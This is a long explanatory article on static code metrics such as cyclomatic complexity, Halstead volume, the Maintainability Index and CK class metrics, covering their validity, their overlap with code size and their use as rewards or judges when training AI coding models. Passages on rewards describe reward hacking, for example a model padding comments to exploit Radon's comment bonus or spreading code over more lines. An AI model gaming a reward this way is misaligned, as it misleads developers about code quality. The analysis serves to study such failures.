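# Static code metrics as feedback for AI coders: what they measure and whether they can be trusted as rewards or judges

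## What static code metrics count and what makes a metric valid

A static code metric is a number that a tool computes from source code without running it. The simplest is a count of lines. Others count branches, levels of nesting, links between classes, or the rule violations that a checking tool reports. Since the 1970s, software engineers have proposed such metrics to help decide which parts of a system should be tested more, rewritten or split into smaller pieces. Tempero and Ralph (2026), in *Making Software Metrics Useful*, note that developers rarely consult metrics, even for ordinary decisions such as whether to restructure a class.

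More recently, researchers have used static metrics to develop language models that write code. They train models to raise the scores, and use the scores to filter training data, rank finished programs and guide revisions. Tests can establish that a generated program returns the right outputs, but a program can pass every test and still be hard to read, hard to change or open to attack. Static metrics score some of these other qualities without a human reader or a set of tests. Whether the scores can be trusted for these uses depends on what they measure, which depends in turn on how tools compute them.

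### One function, five numbers

The following Python function adds up every number in a table that exceeds a given limit.

```python
def total_over(rows, limit):
    total = 0
    for row in rows:
        for cell in row:
            if cell > limit:
                total += cell
    return total
```

Lines of code (LOC), the standard measure of size, is 7, but even this count depends on which lines are included. *Introduction to Code Metrics*, the manual for the Python metrics tool Radon, distinguishes total lines, source lines and logical lines, which each contain exactly one statement. LOC normally means source lines, which exclude blanks and comments.

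Cyclomatic complexity counts branching. McCabe (1976) proposed it in *A Complexity Measure* as an alternative to the size limits that companies then placed on program modules, such as fifty lines at IBM. McCabe pointed out that a fifty-line program of 25 consecutive if-statements can have 33.5 million distinct paths, and that testers would probably cover only a small percentage of them. Loops add even more, because each extra iteration creates a new path. McCabe therefore counted only linearly independent paths, a basic set whose combinations generate all the others.

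The calculation treats the program as a graph in which each block of straight-line code is a node and each possible jump between blocks is an edge. With e edges, n nodes and p separate routines, the complexity is

v = e − n + 2p

The graph of total_over has six nodes: the opening assignment, the two loop headers, the if, the addition and the return. The loop headers and the if have two exits each, and the assignment and the addition have one each, which makes eight edges, so v = 8 − 6 + 2 = 4. McCabe also gave a shortcut, which is to count the decisions and add one. The two loops and the if are three decisions, which again gives 4. A compound condition such as "a and b" counts as two decisions. McCabe advised project teams to keep each module at 10 or below, which he called "reasonable, but not magical", and he let programmers exceed this limit for large case statements. Adding statements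 that make no decisions leaves v unchanged, so the definition is independent of length, although in real code the two tend to rise together.

Halstead volume, which Maurice Halstead published in 1977, treats a program as a string of operators (what acts) and operands (what the operators act on). If keywords and symbols count as operators and punctuation does not count at all, total_over has 8 operators, 7 of them distinct: def, =, for-in, if, >, += and return. It has 14 operands, also 7 of them distinct: the function's own name, rows, limit, total, row, cell and 0. Volume is the total length multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct symbols:

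V = (8 + 14) × log₂(7 + 7) = 22 × 3.81 ≈ 83.8

Halstead derived other quantities from the same counts. Difficulty is half the number of distinct operators times the average number of uses per distinct operand, here 3.5 × 2 = 7. Effort is difficulty times volume, about 586. Effort divided by 18 is supposed to give the number of seconds needed to write the program, here 33. Volume divided by 3,000 is supposed to give the number of bugs delivered with it, here 0.03. A tool that counted brackets and commas as operators would report different figures for the same seven lines.

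Cognitive Complexity is the most recent of the five metrics. Campbell (2021), in *Cognitive Complexity*, a white paper from the code-analysis company SonarSource, set out to measure how hard control flow is to follow. Each break in the code's top-to-bottom flow adds one point, plus another for each level of nesting around it. In total_over, the outer loop adds 1, the inner loop 2 and the if 3, for a total of 6.

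Campbell compares a function that sums prime numbers, using two nested loops and a jump to a label, with a function that turns a number into a word through a switch statement. Both have a cyclomatic complexity of 4, but the first has a Cognitive Complexity of 7 and the second has 1, because a whole switch adds a single point however many cases it holds. An else adds one point but no nesting penalty, a run of identical logical operators adds one point in total, recursion adds one, and an early return adds nothing. In the white paper, Campbell abandons mathematical models in favour of rules that turn programmers' intuition into numbers, so the weights rest on judgment about readers rather than measurements of them.

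The Maintainability Index combines three of these quantities. Its original formula is

MI = 171 − 5.2 ln(V) − 0.23 G − 16.2 ln(L)

where V is Halstead volume, G cyclomatic complexity and L lines of code. Higher is better, and total_over scores 115.5. Microsoft's *Maintainability Index Range and Meaning* (2007) explains how the company adapted the formula for its Visual Studio programming environment. The original has no lower bound, and its negative values told developers little, so Microsoft set them all to zero and multiplied the rest by 100/171. On that scale total_over scores 67.6, well inside the band of 20 to 100 that Visual Studio marks green. Yellow runs from 10 to 19 and red from 0 to 9.

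Because of the weights, one more decision in total_over would lower its score by only 0.23 points on the original scale, while an eighth line would lower it by 2.2, before any change in volume. A variant from the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) replaces the natural logarithms with base-2 logarithms, which lowers total_over's score to 91.4, and adds a bonus for comments, 50 sin(√(2.4C)), where C is the percentage of comment lines converted to radians. On Radon's 0 to 100 scale, which includes the comment bonus, a file in which a quarter of the lines are comments gains about 25 points, whatever the comments contain. Radon's manual describes the index as very experimental and advises users to take it less seriously than the other metrics.

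### Class metrics and analyser warnings

Object-oriented languages group functions, called methods, and the data they use into classes, so measuring object-oriented code requires metrics for how classes relate to one another. The best-known set is the CK metrics, named after Shyam Chidamber and Chris Kemerer. *Towards a Metrics Suite for Object Oriented Design* bases the suite on measurement theory and the views of experienced developers. The 1994 version has six metrics.

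| Metric | What it counts for one class |
|---|---|
| Weighted methods per class (WMC) | Its methods, each weighted by its complexity |
| Depth of inheritance tree (DIT) | Levels between the class and the top of the inheritance hierarchy |
| Number of children (NOC) | Classes that inherit directly from it |
| Coupling between objects (CBO) | Other classes it connects to, through calls, field accesses, inheritance, arguments, return types or exceptions |
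| Response for a class (RFC) | Methods that can run when the class receives a call |
| Lack of cohesion in methods (LCOM) | How far its methods work on separate data |

The suite doesn't specify the weights in WMC. According to ckjm's *Metric Descriptions*, that tool gives every method a weight of 1, so WMC is simply the number of methods. SciTools' *Chidamber & Kemerer*, part of the documentation for the commercial analyser Understand, lists both that version and one that adds up the methods' cyclomatic complexity. Two papers can therefore report WMC values that were calculated differently.

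An analyser warning is a rule violation that a linter or other static analysis tool reports at a particular place in the code. The rules cover very different problems. *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO* (Robeyns and Aitchison, 2025) uses a typical collection for Python: Pylint reports functions with too many arguments and missing documentation, Vulture reports unused code, Mypy reports inconsistent types, and Bandit reports security risks such as weak hash algorithms and injected shell commands. A count of warnings therefore treats missing documentation and a security risk as equal unless someone assigns weights. A tool can also turn a metric into a warning by setting a threshold. LLVM's *readability-function-cognitive-complexity*, a check for C and C++, flags any function whose Cognitive Complexity exceeds 25.

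### Whether the number measures what its name suggests

total_over has four independent paths, but whether it is "complex", and whether 67.6 describes its "maintainability", is harder to establish. Complexity and maintainability are constructs, properties that researchers can't observe directly and have to infer from things they can count. Software researchers borrowed their vocabulary for this problem from psychologists, who face it when they measure intelligence or job satisfaction. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure supports inferences about the property it is named after.

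Validity differs from reliability, which is consistency of measurement. *Teaching Software Metrology* (Ralph, Kuutila and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of judging an open-source project's quality by its GitHub stars. Everyone who counts the stars gets the same number, but it is a very poor guide to quality. Repeatability can likewise easily make static metrics seem accurate, since a given version of a tool gives the same file the same score every time.

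A useful first check is the representation condition from measurement theory, which requires a metric to rank pieces of code in the same order as a direct comparison of the property being measured. A function that turns month numbers into names through a twelve-way case statement has a cyclomatic complexity of 12, against 4 for total_over, yet few readers would find it the harder of the two. Tempero and Ralph conclude from pairs like this that cyclomatic complexity fails the condition as a measure of complexity, though it meets it perfectly as a measure of the number of independent paths. Because it correlates with complexity, they would still use it as one indicator among several, alongside nesting and the intricacy of conditions, in a statistical model that estimates complexity from what the indicators share.

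A measure has content validity if it covers all the facets of the property it is meant to measure. Renaming the variables of total_over to a, b, c, d and e makes the function harder to read but changes none of the five numbers, because none of them depends on whether a name is meaningful. CBO has the same problem as a measure of coupling between classes. Coupling has a direction, a strength and a level of detail, and CBO combines these into a single count.

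Convergent validity is agreement with other measures of the same property. Two variants of LCOM, LCOM2 and LCOM5, are both meant to measure cohesion, so they should correlate strongly. *Assessing the Construct Validity of Object-Oriented, Class-Level Code Quality Metrics* (Arif, Kuutila and Ralph, 2026) found that they do not. Measures can also agree simply because they are nearly the same count, as lines with comments, lines without comments and logical lines do almost perfectly. Ralph and colleagues therefore recommend indicators of size that differ in kind, such as numbers of methods, fields and classes together with one version of LOC.

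Discriminant validity, conversely, requires that a measure not agree too closely with measures of something else. A complexity metric should correlate more strongly with other complexity metrics than with lines of code. Ralph and colleagues suggest testing whether the weakest correlation among indicators of one construct exceeds the strongest correlation between indicators of different constructs. This test is hard for code metrics to pass because so many of them grow with the length of the code.

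A metric has predictive validity if it forecasts the outcomes that, in theory, the measured property should affect. McCabe's paper describes an early, informal test. A project team gave McCabe 24 Fortran subroutines from a graphics system, several with complexities between 16 and 64, and the ranking by complexity closely matched the team's own ranking by reliability. But the team had picked those routines because they were troublesome, and the paper didn't report a correlation coefficient. *Psychometrics in Behavioral Software Engineering* (2020) suggests, as a rule of thumb, that a correlation above 0.5 with the outcome is acceptable. Even a high correlation doesn't show that a metric measures the intended property. Longer files have more places for mistakes, so a metric that only tracks length will predict faults without measuring complexity.

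In a rare test of many metrics at once, Arif and colleagues took three tools that together compute 96 class-level metrics, excluded the metrics that did not suit the analysis, and ran the tools on Apache Maven, a Java project with about 1,300 classes. They grouped the metrics using exploratory factor analysis, which finds sets of variables that rise and fall together, then checked the grouping on 22 randomly selected open-source projects. Twenty-four metrics remained, in six groups: size, cohesion, incoming coupling, outgoing coupling, and two kinds of inheritance. Ten others matched no known dimension of quality, and another ten were too weakly tied to their group to keep. Some CK metrics seemed to measure something other than what their designers intended. The analysis found no complexity group, partly because the researchers had excluded class scores that only sum the scores of individual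 methods. The result supports the 24 metrics as measures of structure, but it doesn't show whether that structure matters to anyone.

### From structure to consequences

Size, nesting, coupling and cohesion are internal properties of the code. The people who pay for software care about external outcomes: how many defects the code contains, how much effort it takes to maintain, and how well a person can understand it. The internal properties are thought to affect these outcomes. High coupling, for example, is supposed to increase maintenance effort because a change to one class forces changes in the classes connected to it, and to increase defects because a programmer may miss one of those changes. Any of these steps may not happen. If nobody ever edits a heavily coupled class, its coupling adds no maintenance effort.

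Measures of the outcomes have validity problems too. Ralph and colleagues note that one well-known study defined a bug as a request for corrective maintenance, while a standard from the engineering body IEEE has four definitions, none of which involves a request. A user and a developer can also disagree about whether a confusing error message is a bug. Hours spent on maintenance are rarely recorded, so researchers often use change-proneness instead, which is how often or how much a piece of code is later modified. Measuring how well people understand code takes experiments in which readers may report how hard the code seemed, answer questions about it or be timed, and these methods can give different results.

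Some strong candidates for predicting problems in code are process metrics, which come from a file's history rather than its text. They include how often the file changed, how many lines each change touched, and how many people worked on it. A newly generated program has no such history, so the model's developers are left with tests, human or automated review, and whatever they can measure from the program's text.

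### Four jobs for a metric

Developers of AI coders can use a static metric in four ways, and a metric that is good enough for one may be useless for another.

Filtering training data is the least demanding use of a metric. A developer scores a large pool of existing programs and removes those beyond some threshold before training a model on the rest. Most of the programmers who wrote that code were not trying to improve its score, so correlations from studies of human code apply to it fairly directly. Predictive validity on average is enough, because wrongly discarding a few thousand files from a pool of millions hardly matters. Errors that always fall on the same kind of code are more serious. For example, a cap on cyclomatic complexity would remove parsers and similar programs, which branch heavily because of what they do, and the model would learn less about writing them.

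As a judge, a metric scores finished programs, either to compare models or to choose between candidates. The usual way to choose is best-of-n, where the model writes n answers to one problem and a scorer keeps the highest-ranked. *CVeDRL* (Shi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the scorer runs generated tests and keeps the program that passes the most. A developer could add a static metric to break ties, but the metric would have to rank solutions to the same problem correctly. A study showing that the most complex files in a large system have the most faults is weak evidence that it can, because those files also differ in purpose, age and size. Comparing models with each other or with human programmers also requires what statisticians call measurement invariance, which means that a given score must mean the same thing in each group. If one model comments every line and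 another comments none, Radon's Maintainability Index will score their code differently for a reason that may have little to do with maintenance.

In a revision loop, the model receives the metric or warning as text, edits its program, and the tool runs again. An overall score such as 67.6 is of little use here because it doesn't show what to change. LLVM's check has an option that lists every statement contributing to a function's Cognitive Complexity and the points each one adds, which is much more useful for revision. For this purpose, a metric is valid if each warning points to a real problem and the natural way to silence the warning also removes the problem. Accuracy across thousands of files doesn't guarantee that a particular warning meets either condition.

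The most demanding use of a metric is as a reward, the number that reinforcement learning trains a model to increase. Training shifts the model toward whatever raises the score, including kinds of code that were rare or absent in the studies that validated the metric. Raising the score therefore has to improve the code however the model does it, even if high-scoring code already tends to be good. Content validity becomes critical because any facet the metric leaves out can get worse without lowering the score, as the variable names in total_over did. Reward hacking means raising the reward without improving what it was meant to measure, and Radon's comment bonus gives a model an obvious way to do it. Metric designers have long known that people also respond to measurement. In *Cognitive Complexity, Because Testability != Understandability*, Campbell expected programmers to try to improve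 whatever SonarSource measured, and so chose the counting rules to encourage clean code.

### How a score trains a model

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from scores on its own attempts and doesn't need a correct answer to copy. It writes a program, a scorer assigns a reward, and training makes programs with high rewards more likely. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than fifty papers, published between 2018 and 2025, on rewards for programming and related tasks. It sorts the rewards into three families: checks by a tool, such as compiling the program or running its tests; similarity to a reference answer; and scores from another trained model. Static metrics belong to the first family. Tool checks are attractive for training because they are repeatable and don't drift as the models change, but a wrong measure is just as repeatable.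 The survey recommends tests as the main reward where they are available, with other signals as support.

A common training method is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, in which the model's answers to one prompt compete with each other. The model writes a group of G answers, and the scorer gives each a reward, r₁ to r_G. The method then computes an advantage for every answer:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

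Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Robeyns and Aitchison used this method with a reward based partly on analyser warnings. They give every token (a word or fragment of a word) in an answer the same advantage, so the model gets no indication of which line led to the score. A limit on the size of each update and a penalty for moving away from a reference model keep training stable.

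Suppose four answers receive rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5. The mean is 0.7 and the standard deviation is about 0.141, so the advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Rewards of 0.71, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.69 would give exactly the same advantages. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the differences, so a tiny difference in the metric affects the model's training as strongly as a large one.

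When the reward is the sum of test results and a static metric, and some answers fail, the tests can account for much of the difference in reward between answers. Once all four answers pass, the test term is the same for each, so subtracting the mean cancels it, and the metric alone determines which program the model learns to prefer.

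## How much of each metric is code size

If a static metric used as a reward mostly tracks code length, training will mostly favour shorter programs, and a developer could get the same result by counting lines. It therefore helps to know how closely each metric tracks size before asking what it predicts.

Some overlap between these metrics and code size is unavoidable. An if or a loop usually takes up at least one line, so longer functions have room for more of them. Each new statement adds operators and operands, which raise Halstead volume. A class with many methods has more chances to call other classes. A metric tells us more than line count does only if it varies among pieces of code of the same length.

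Researchers usually express the overlap as R², the square of the correlation coefficient. It is the share of the variation in one measure that a straight-line formula based on the other accounts for. It ranges from 0, where a straight-line formula based on line count predicts complexity no better than guessing the average every time, to 1, where line count gives the exact complexity of every function.

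### The dispute over cyclomatic complexity

*Empirical analysis of the relationship between CC and SLOC* (Landman, Serebrenik and colleagues, 2015) found 33 earlier studies that had compared cyclomatic complexity with lines of code. Most reported an R² above 0.5, and many researchers had concluded from such results that cyclomatic complexity was redundant. *A critique of cyclomatic complexity as a software metric* (Shepperd, 1988) reviewed the first decade of evidence and concluded that for a large class of software the metric was "no more than a proxy for" lines of code, which McCabe had wanted it to replace.

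Shepperd also considered why the correlation varied so much between studies. Operating systems consist largely of decisions, so their branch and line counts rise together. Programs that mostly calculate can have long stretches of code without a branch, so their line count can rise without their branch count. Programmers can also move decisions out of the control flow by replacing a chain of if-statements with a table that lists the action for each case. This lowers cyclomatic complexity, but a tester still has to check the same boundary cases.

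In 2009 Jay and colleagues compared cyclomatic complexity with lines of code across 2,200 open-source projects and argued for a stable linear relationship. After taking logarithms of both measures, they obtained an R² of 0.78 for Java files, 0.83 for C and 0.73 for C++. These values rose to 0.87, 0.93 and 0.97 when they applied a procedure based on running medians, which smooths out random error. Landman and colleagues pointed out that counts of lines and branches contain no random error, so the smoothing removed real differences between files.

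Herraiz and Hassan also concluded, in a chapter of Oram and Wilson's *Making Software* (2010), that complexity metrics gave no information that a line count didn't, at least for C files containing actual implementations. They studied files from the Arch Linux distribution. In the implementation files, the logarithms of lines and cyclomatic complexity had an R² of 0.69. Halstead's metrics were more strongly correlated with size. The blog post *Lines of code are useful* from Entropic Thoughts gives a correlation of 0.91, which is an R² of about 0.83. In header files, which mainly declare what other files implement, cyclomatic complexity was almost unrelated to length, but only because these files contain no loops or branches and so get the minimum score however long they are. A low correlation with size therefore doesn't prove that a metric measures something useful.

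*Defect patterns and software metric correlations in a mature ubiquitous system* (2019), a study of one long-established software library, reports the highest R² for executable lines, 0.93. It found about one decision for every four executable lines and compared the two metrics to noisy temperature readings in Fahrenheit and Centigrade. But the researchers forced the fitted line through zero. For such a line, statistical software normally calculates R² relative to zero instead of the average, which tends to give a higher figure, so 0.93 isn't comparable with the other results.

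### Why files look more redundant than functions

Most of the newer studies added up the complexity of all the functions in a file before comparing the total with the file's length. Landman and colleagues tested the effect of this summing on 17.6 million Java methods and 6.3 million C functions from open-source software.

| What they compared | R², Java | R², C |
|---|---|---|
| Individual methods or functions | 0.40 | 0.43 |
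| Sums over all methods or functions in a file | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Individual methods or functions, after taking logarithms | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Sums over a file, after taking logarithms | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The first figure for C was originally 0.44. A 2017 *Corrigendum* lowered it and fixed several graphs without changing the conclusions.

Summing lines and complexity over a file raises their correlation because both totals grow with the number of functions. If one file has three functions and another has thirty similar ones, the second has about ten times the lines and complexity, however the two are related within each function. Averaging can have an even stronger effect. In a 1984 study of Fortran code, Basili and Perricone found no correlation between the size and complexity of individual modules. They then sorted the modules into five groups by size, averaged the complexity of each group, and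 got an R² of 0.94 from the five averages.

Taking logarithms raises R² because it shrinks the differences among very long functions, where complexity varies most. Half of the Java methods had three lines or fewer, and about two thirds had no branches at all, so for most methods complexity adds almost no information beyond length. Length predicts complexity less well in longer methods. R² was 0.30 among the longest tenth, with at least 20 lines, and 0.21 among the longest hundredth, with at least 77. With rare exceptions, Java methods of 100 lines had complexities from 1 to about 40. Different counting rules did not explain the gap from earlier studies, because leaving out compound conditions raised R² for Java only from 0.40 to 0.41.

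Landman and colleagues concluded that cyclomatic complexity is not redundant with line count for individual functions, and their evidence is stronger than that of the studies they were answering. Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different units of code. Adding up complexity over a whole generated file gives something close to a line count. Scoring each function separately preserves more information, but mainly for functions longer than most in the Java sample.

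Class-level metrics can overlap for the same reason. *Evaluating the Dependency Between Cyclomatic Complexity and Response For Class* (2024) found a correlation of 0.79 between class-level cyclomatic complexity and response for class (RFC) across 862,517 Java classes. The researchers took this as support for designing classes with fewer methods. But both metrics can rise because a class has more methods, and their correlation doesn't show that either affects maintenance.

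### Sorting 63 class metrics

Arif and colleagues used factor analysis to study how many different properties a large set of metrics measures, which comparing two metrics at a time can't show. They analyzed 63 class-level metrics from three tools, Designite, JHawk and Understand. They classified 35 of the metrics as measures of size, 11 as coupling, 11 as inheritance and 6 as cohesion, relying mostly on the tools' own documentation. They then estimated a loading for each metric, the strength of its link to an underlying factor. A metric with a loading near 1 on the size factor, for example, is almost entirely a measure of size.

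| Result | Number of metrics |
|---|---|
| Upheld as measures of the intended property | 24 |
| Loaded on the wrong factor | 10 |
| Matched no factor | 10 |
| Loaded too weakly when checked on the 22 other projects | 10 |
| Inconclusive, because they nearly duplicated other metrics | 9 |

The cohesion metric LCOM2 was one of the ten metrics on the wrong factor. It loaded on size, and its usual definition may be why. LCOM2 is usually the number of method pairs that share no data minus the number that do. A class with 5 methods has 10 pairs and a class with 20 has 190, so larger classes can reach higher scores. Among the other CK metrics, RFC had too little in common with any factor, and number of children loaded only weakly on inheritance.

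Eleven of the 24 upheld metrics measure size by counting lines, statements or semicolons. The number of methods had a loading of only 0.36 in the final model and was among the ten weak metrics, although it seems an equally natural measure of size. The size factor therefore mainly measures the amount of text in a class, and a large number of short methods barely affects it.

The factors were much more distinct than the individual metrics might suggest. Size correlated at 0.31 with outgoing coupling, 0.16 with cohesion and 0.15 with incoming coupling, and almost not at all with either kind of inheritance. Well-chosen coupling and inheritance metrics therefore measure something that a line count does not.

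The tools also gave different results for metrics with the same name. Designite's depth of inheritance tree correlated at just 0.27 with JHawk's version and 0.33 with Understand's. Lines of code loaded on size at 0.95 for JHawk and 0.99 for Understand, but at 0.39 for Designite. JHawk's coupling between objects measured incoming coupling, while Understand's measured outgoing coupling, so a team that switched from one tool to the other would be rewarding a different property under the same name.

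Arif and colleagues left out summed method scores such as cyclomatic complexity, so their results can't show whether complexity is distinct from size. Before moving to the 22 projects, they also removed metrics that loaded on the wrong factor, such as LCOM2, which made the remaining factors look more separate. The two cohesion metrics they upheld are both variants of LCOM from a single tool, and may agree because they count nearly the same thing.

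The researchers also didn't report overall fit indices, which compare the correlations that a model implies with those in the data. They said they wanted to test individual metrics, not build the best-fitting model. Without the indices, readers can't tell how well the six factors together describe the 22 projects, because individual loadings can be high even in a model that fits poorly.

### The Maintainability Index with numbers

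Composite scores have the same problem in another form, because their weights determine how much each ingredient counts. Take a function with a Halstead volume of 300, 20 lines and a cyclomatic complexity of 4. On Visual Studio's scale of 0 to 100, its Maintainability Index is

MI = (171 − 5.2 ln 300 − 0.23 × 4 − 16.2 ln 20) × 100/171

= (171 − 29.7 − 0.9 − 48.5) × 100/171 ≈ 53.7

Doubling the complexity from 4 to 8 lowers the score by about half a point, to 53.2. Doubling the lines and the volume while leaving complexity at 4 lowers it by 8.7 points, to 45.1. Adding branches alone would lower the score that much only after about 65 more decisions. Because lines and volume enter the formula as logarithms, doubling both lowers the score by 8.7 points whatever the function's starting size, as long as the score stays above zero.

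The index is so dependent on length that a formula using only lines can nearly reproduce it. Shape of Code's *Halstead/McCabe* (2025), a post on a blog about software engineering data, used measurements of about 730,000 Java methods to estimate the other two ingredients from length:

volume ≈ 18 × lines^1.2

complexity ≈ 0.45 × lines^0.71

The index calculated from these estimates was within 10% of its true value for 99.7% of the methods and within 5% for 98.6%. For the 20-line function above, the lines-only version gives about 51.1 instead of 53.7.

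The post presents this as evidence that both Halstead's and McCabe's metrics are complicated ways of counting lines, but the test proves little about cyclomatic complexity, which has such a small weight in the index that almost any plausible estimate of it would have worked. The result does show that the Maintainability Index measures little besides length. The index's weights are also based on little data. According to the same post, its creators fitted about fifty regression models to engineers' subjective ratings of eight suites of programs, with roughly 28,500 lines in total, and chose one as the equation.

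In versions with a comment bonus, comments can outweigh all of this. The bonus, 50 sin(√(2.4C)), depends on how a tool expresses C, the comment share. Radon expresses it in radians, but a programmer working from the formula alone could easily enter a fraction, such as 0.05, or a percentage, such as 5. The table shows the resulting change on the 0 to 100 scale.

| Comment lines | C in radians (Radon) | C as a fraction | C as a plain percentage |
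|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +12.9 | +9.9 | −9.3 |
| 10% | +17.6 | +13.8 | −28.7 |
| 25% | +25.0 | +20.5 | +29.1 |

With Radon's conversion, a 5% share of comments more than makes up for doubling the function's length. Without it, the sine term rises and falls as the percentage of comments grows, so the same comments can lower the score. Shi and colleagues use the maintainability index to estimate program difficulty when training a model to write tests, but they describe C only as the percentage of comment lines, which leaves unclear whether they convert it. Anyone who reproduces such a reward needs to check the code that computes it as well as the printed formula.

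### Why dividing by lines fails

Dividing cyclomatic complexity by lines of code to remove the effect of size gives misleading results, because the count starts at one even for code with no branches. A 5-line function with no branches has a complexity of 1, or 0.2 per line. That is twice the score of a 50-line function with four branches, which has a complexity of 5, or 0.1 per line.

Chowdhury, Holmes and colleagues examined this problem in *Revisiting the Debate*, a study of maintenance effort that used Java methods from 47 open-source projects. They expected metrics divided by lines to be unrelated to length, but none of the seven they tried was consistently so. Complexity per line was highest in the shortest methods. In an extreme case from Elasticsearch, a one-line method with one conditional expression had a complexity of 2, or 200 per hundred lines. Leaving out the 1 at which every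 method's complexity count starts weakened the relationship with size but didn't eliminate it.

Dividing by lines of code doesn't fully correct for size, because the metrics don't grow in proportion to length. Shape of Code's estimates imply that complexity per line falls from about 0.23 in a 10-line method to 0.12 in a 100-line method, while Halstead volume per line rises from about 29 to 46. Long methods therefore look better on complexity per line and worse on Halstead volume per line. In the blog's analysis, dividing each metric by the appropriate power of length removed its correlation with length, but those powers came from Java methods and may not hold for other languages or for code written by a model.

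A ratio is also easy to manipulate. If a model spreads the 5-line function over 10 lines, the function's complexity per line drops from 0.2 to 0.1, although its logic hasn't changed.

### Holding size constant

Researchers can control for size without using ratios by testing whether a metric still predicts an outcome, such as the number of faults, among pieces of code of equal size. One technique is partial correlation. The researcher predicts the metric from size and keeps the residuals, which are the differences between the actual and predicted values, then does the same for the outcome and correlates the two sets of residuals. In the Java methods that Landman and colleagues studied, the best straight line predicts a complexity of about 16 for a 100-line method, so a 100-line method with a complexity of 40 has a residual of about 24. Partial correlation tests whether methods that are more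 complex than their length predicts also tend to have more faults than their length predicts.

The same result follows directly from three ordinary correlations. If m is the metric, y the outcome and s size, then

r(m, y given s) = (r(m,y) − r(m,s) × r(y,s)) / √((1 − r(m,s)²)(1 − r(y,s)²))

Suppose a metric has a correlation of 0.5 with faults, and code size has a correlation of 0.6 with faults. If the metric's correlation with size is 0.8, its partial correlation with faults, controlling for size, is only 0.04. If its correlation with size is 0.3, the partial correlation is 0.42. Two metrics with the same correlation with faults can therefore differ greatly in how much they improve on predictions from a line count alone.

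In *Rethinking Complexity Metrics for LLM-Integrated Applications*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) applied this test to 52 metrics, measuring how well each correlated with maintenance activity in the change histories of 118 components from programs built around language models. They controlled for the logarithm of lines of code because a few very large pieces of code would otherwise dominate. Forty-two of the metrics lost their significance, including cyclomatic complexity, whose partial correlation was 0.06. RFC kept a correlation of 0.30. Halstead's length and volume also remained significant, but their correlations were weak, and Xu and colleagues attributed them to size effects that the control had not removed. Lines of code is only one measure of size, so a metric can pass the test by capturing aspects of size that lines of code misses. The programs are also unusual, since much of their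 logic is in prompts, which code metrics don't measure. Still, the method is widely accepted, partly because El Emam and colleagues had shown that most CK metrics were no longer associated with faults after controlling for class size.

Regression is another way to control for size. Chowdhury and colleagues first predicted a maintenance outcome from size alone and recorded how well the model fitted. They then added one metric and checked whether the fit improved and whether the metric's coefficient was statistically significant. They did this separately for each of the 47 projects, which kept the largest ones from dominating the result.

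When a metric is closely correlated with code size, its apparent importance can depend on the order in which variables are listed in a model. Jiarpakdee, Tantithamthavorn and Hassan (2018), in *The Impact of Correlated Metrics on Defect Models*, showed that a common procedure, the default in the statistical language R, attributes to the first variable all the variation it can explain and to each later variable only what remains. Listing complexity before size can therefore make complexity look important, an effect that can vanish if size is listed first. Testing each metric after all the others avoids this problem, although Jiarpakdee and colleagues also recommend removing closely correlated metrics beforehand.

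Researchers often use the variance inflation factor to find metrics that overlap heavily with others in a model. The factor is 1/(1 − R²), where R² measures how well the other metrics predict the one being tested. A common rule is to drop a metric when its factor exceeds 5, which corresponds to an R² of 0.8. In a model with only lines and cyclomatic complexity, Landman and colleagues' R² of 0.40 for Java methods gives a factor of 1.7, so complexity could stay. Their R² of 0.90 for the logarithms of file totals gives a factor of 10, so one of the two would have to be dropped. Researchers usually keep the simpler metric, which tends to favour lines of code.

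Controlling for code size can also hide real effects. If heavy branching causes faults partly by making functions longer, holding length constant removes that part of its effect. A metric that stops predicting faults once size is controlled for may therefore still measure a real cause of them. But it predicts faults no better than a line count does, so anyone who uses it in a reward needs another reason to prefer it.

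## Which metrics and warnings predict defects

The CK metrics gained much of their reputation as defect predictors from a 1996 study by Basili, Briand and Melo, who tested whether each metric was associated with faults in individual classes of eight C++ systems written by students. *The Confounding Effect of Class Size on the Validity of Object-oriented Metrics* (El Emam, Benlarbi and Goel, 1999) lists the results. Coupling between objects (CBO), response for class (RFC), depth of inheritance and number of children all had p-values below 0.0001, so chance alone would almost never produce associations this strong. Weighted methods per class (WMC) had a p-value of 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Classes with more children had fewer faults, perhaps because developers inspected a class more carefully when many others depended on it.

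Later studies mostly agreed about WMC and RFC but not about the other metrics. Deeper inheritance was associated with more faults in the student systems but fewer in an industrial communications system, whose designers had deliberately kept most of the functionality near the top of the hierarchy. CBO was associated with faults in both of those datasets, but not in three C++ subsystems, two traffic simulators or a Java application. Almost all of these studies tested one metric at a time without checking whether the faulty classes were simply longer, which could explain the associations between CK metrics and faults.

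### Faults in a telecommunications framework

El Emam and colleagues used an invented example to show how class size can mislead. Half of its 220 classes are highly coupled, and half have faults.

| | Faulty among highly coupled classes | Faulty among other classes |
|---|---|---|
| All classes | 91 of 110 (83%) | 19 of 110 (17%) |
| Large classes only | 90 of 99 (91%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Small classes only | 1 of 11 (9%) | 9 of 99 (9%) |

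Among classes of similar size, coupling is not associated with faults. The association in the first row arises only because large classes tend to be both highly coupled and faulty.

The researchers then looked for the same pattern in a C++ telecommunications framework. They studied 174 of its classes, which 14 programmers had written and which developers were reusing in commercial switching software. Failures in the field had revealed 192 faults, spread over 70 of the classes. For each metric, the researchers fitted one logistic regression with the metric alone and a second that also included lines of code. If p is the probability that a class has a fault, the second model is

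ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁ × metric + β₂ × lines of code

The results are odds ratios, where 1 means no association. The odds of a fault are the chance of having one divided by the chance of having none. With 70 faulty classes and 104 clean ones, the overall odds are 0.67, a 40% chance. WMC had an odds ratio of 1.74 without controlling for size, so a class one standard deviation higher on WMC had 1.74 times the odds of a fault. Starting from 0.67, that gives odds of 1.17, a 54% chance.

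| Metric | Correlation with lines of code | Odds ratio alone | Odds ratio with size control | Odds ratio of size in the same model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMC | 0.88 | 1.74 | 0.80 | 2.37 |
| RFC | 0.88 | 1.84 | 0.73 | 2.80 |
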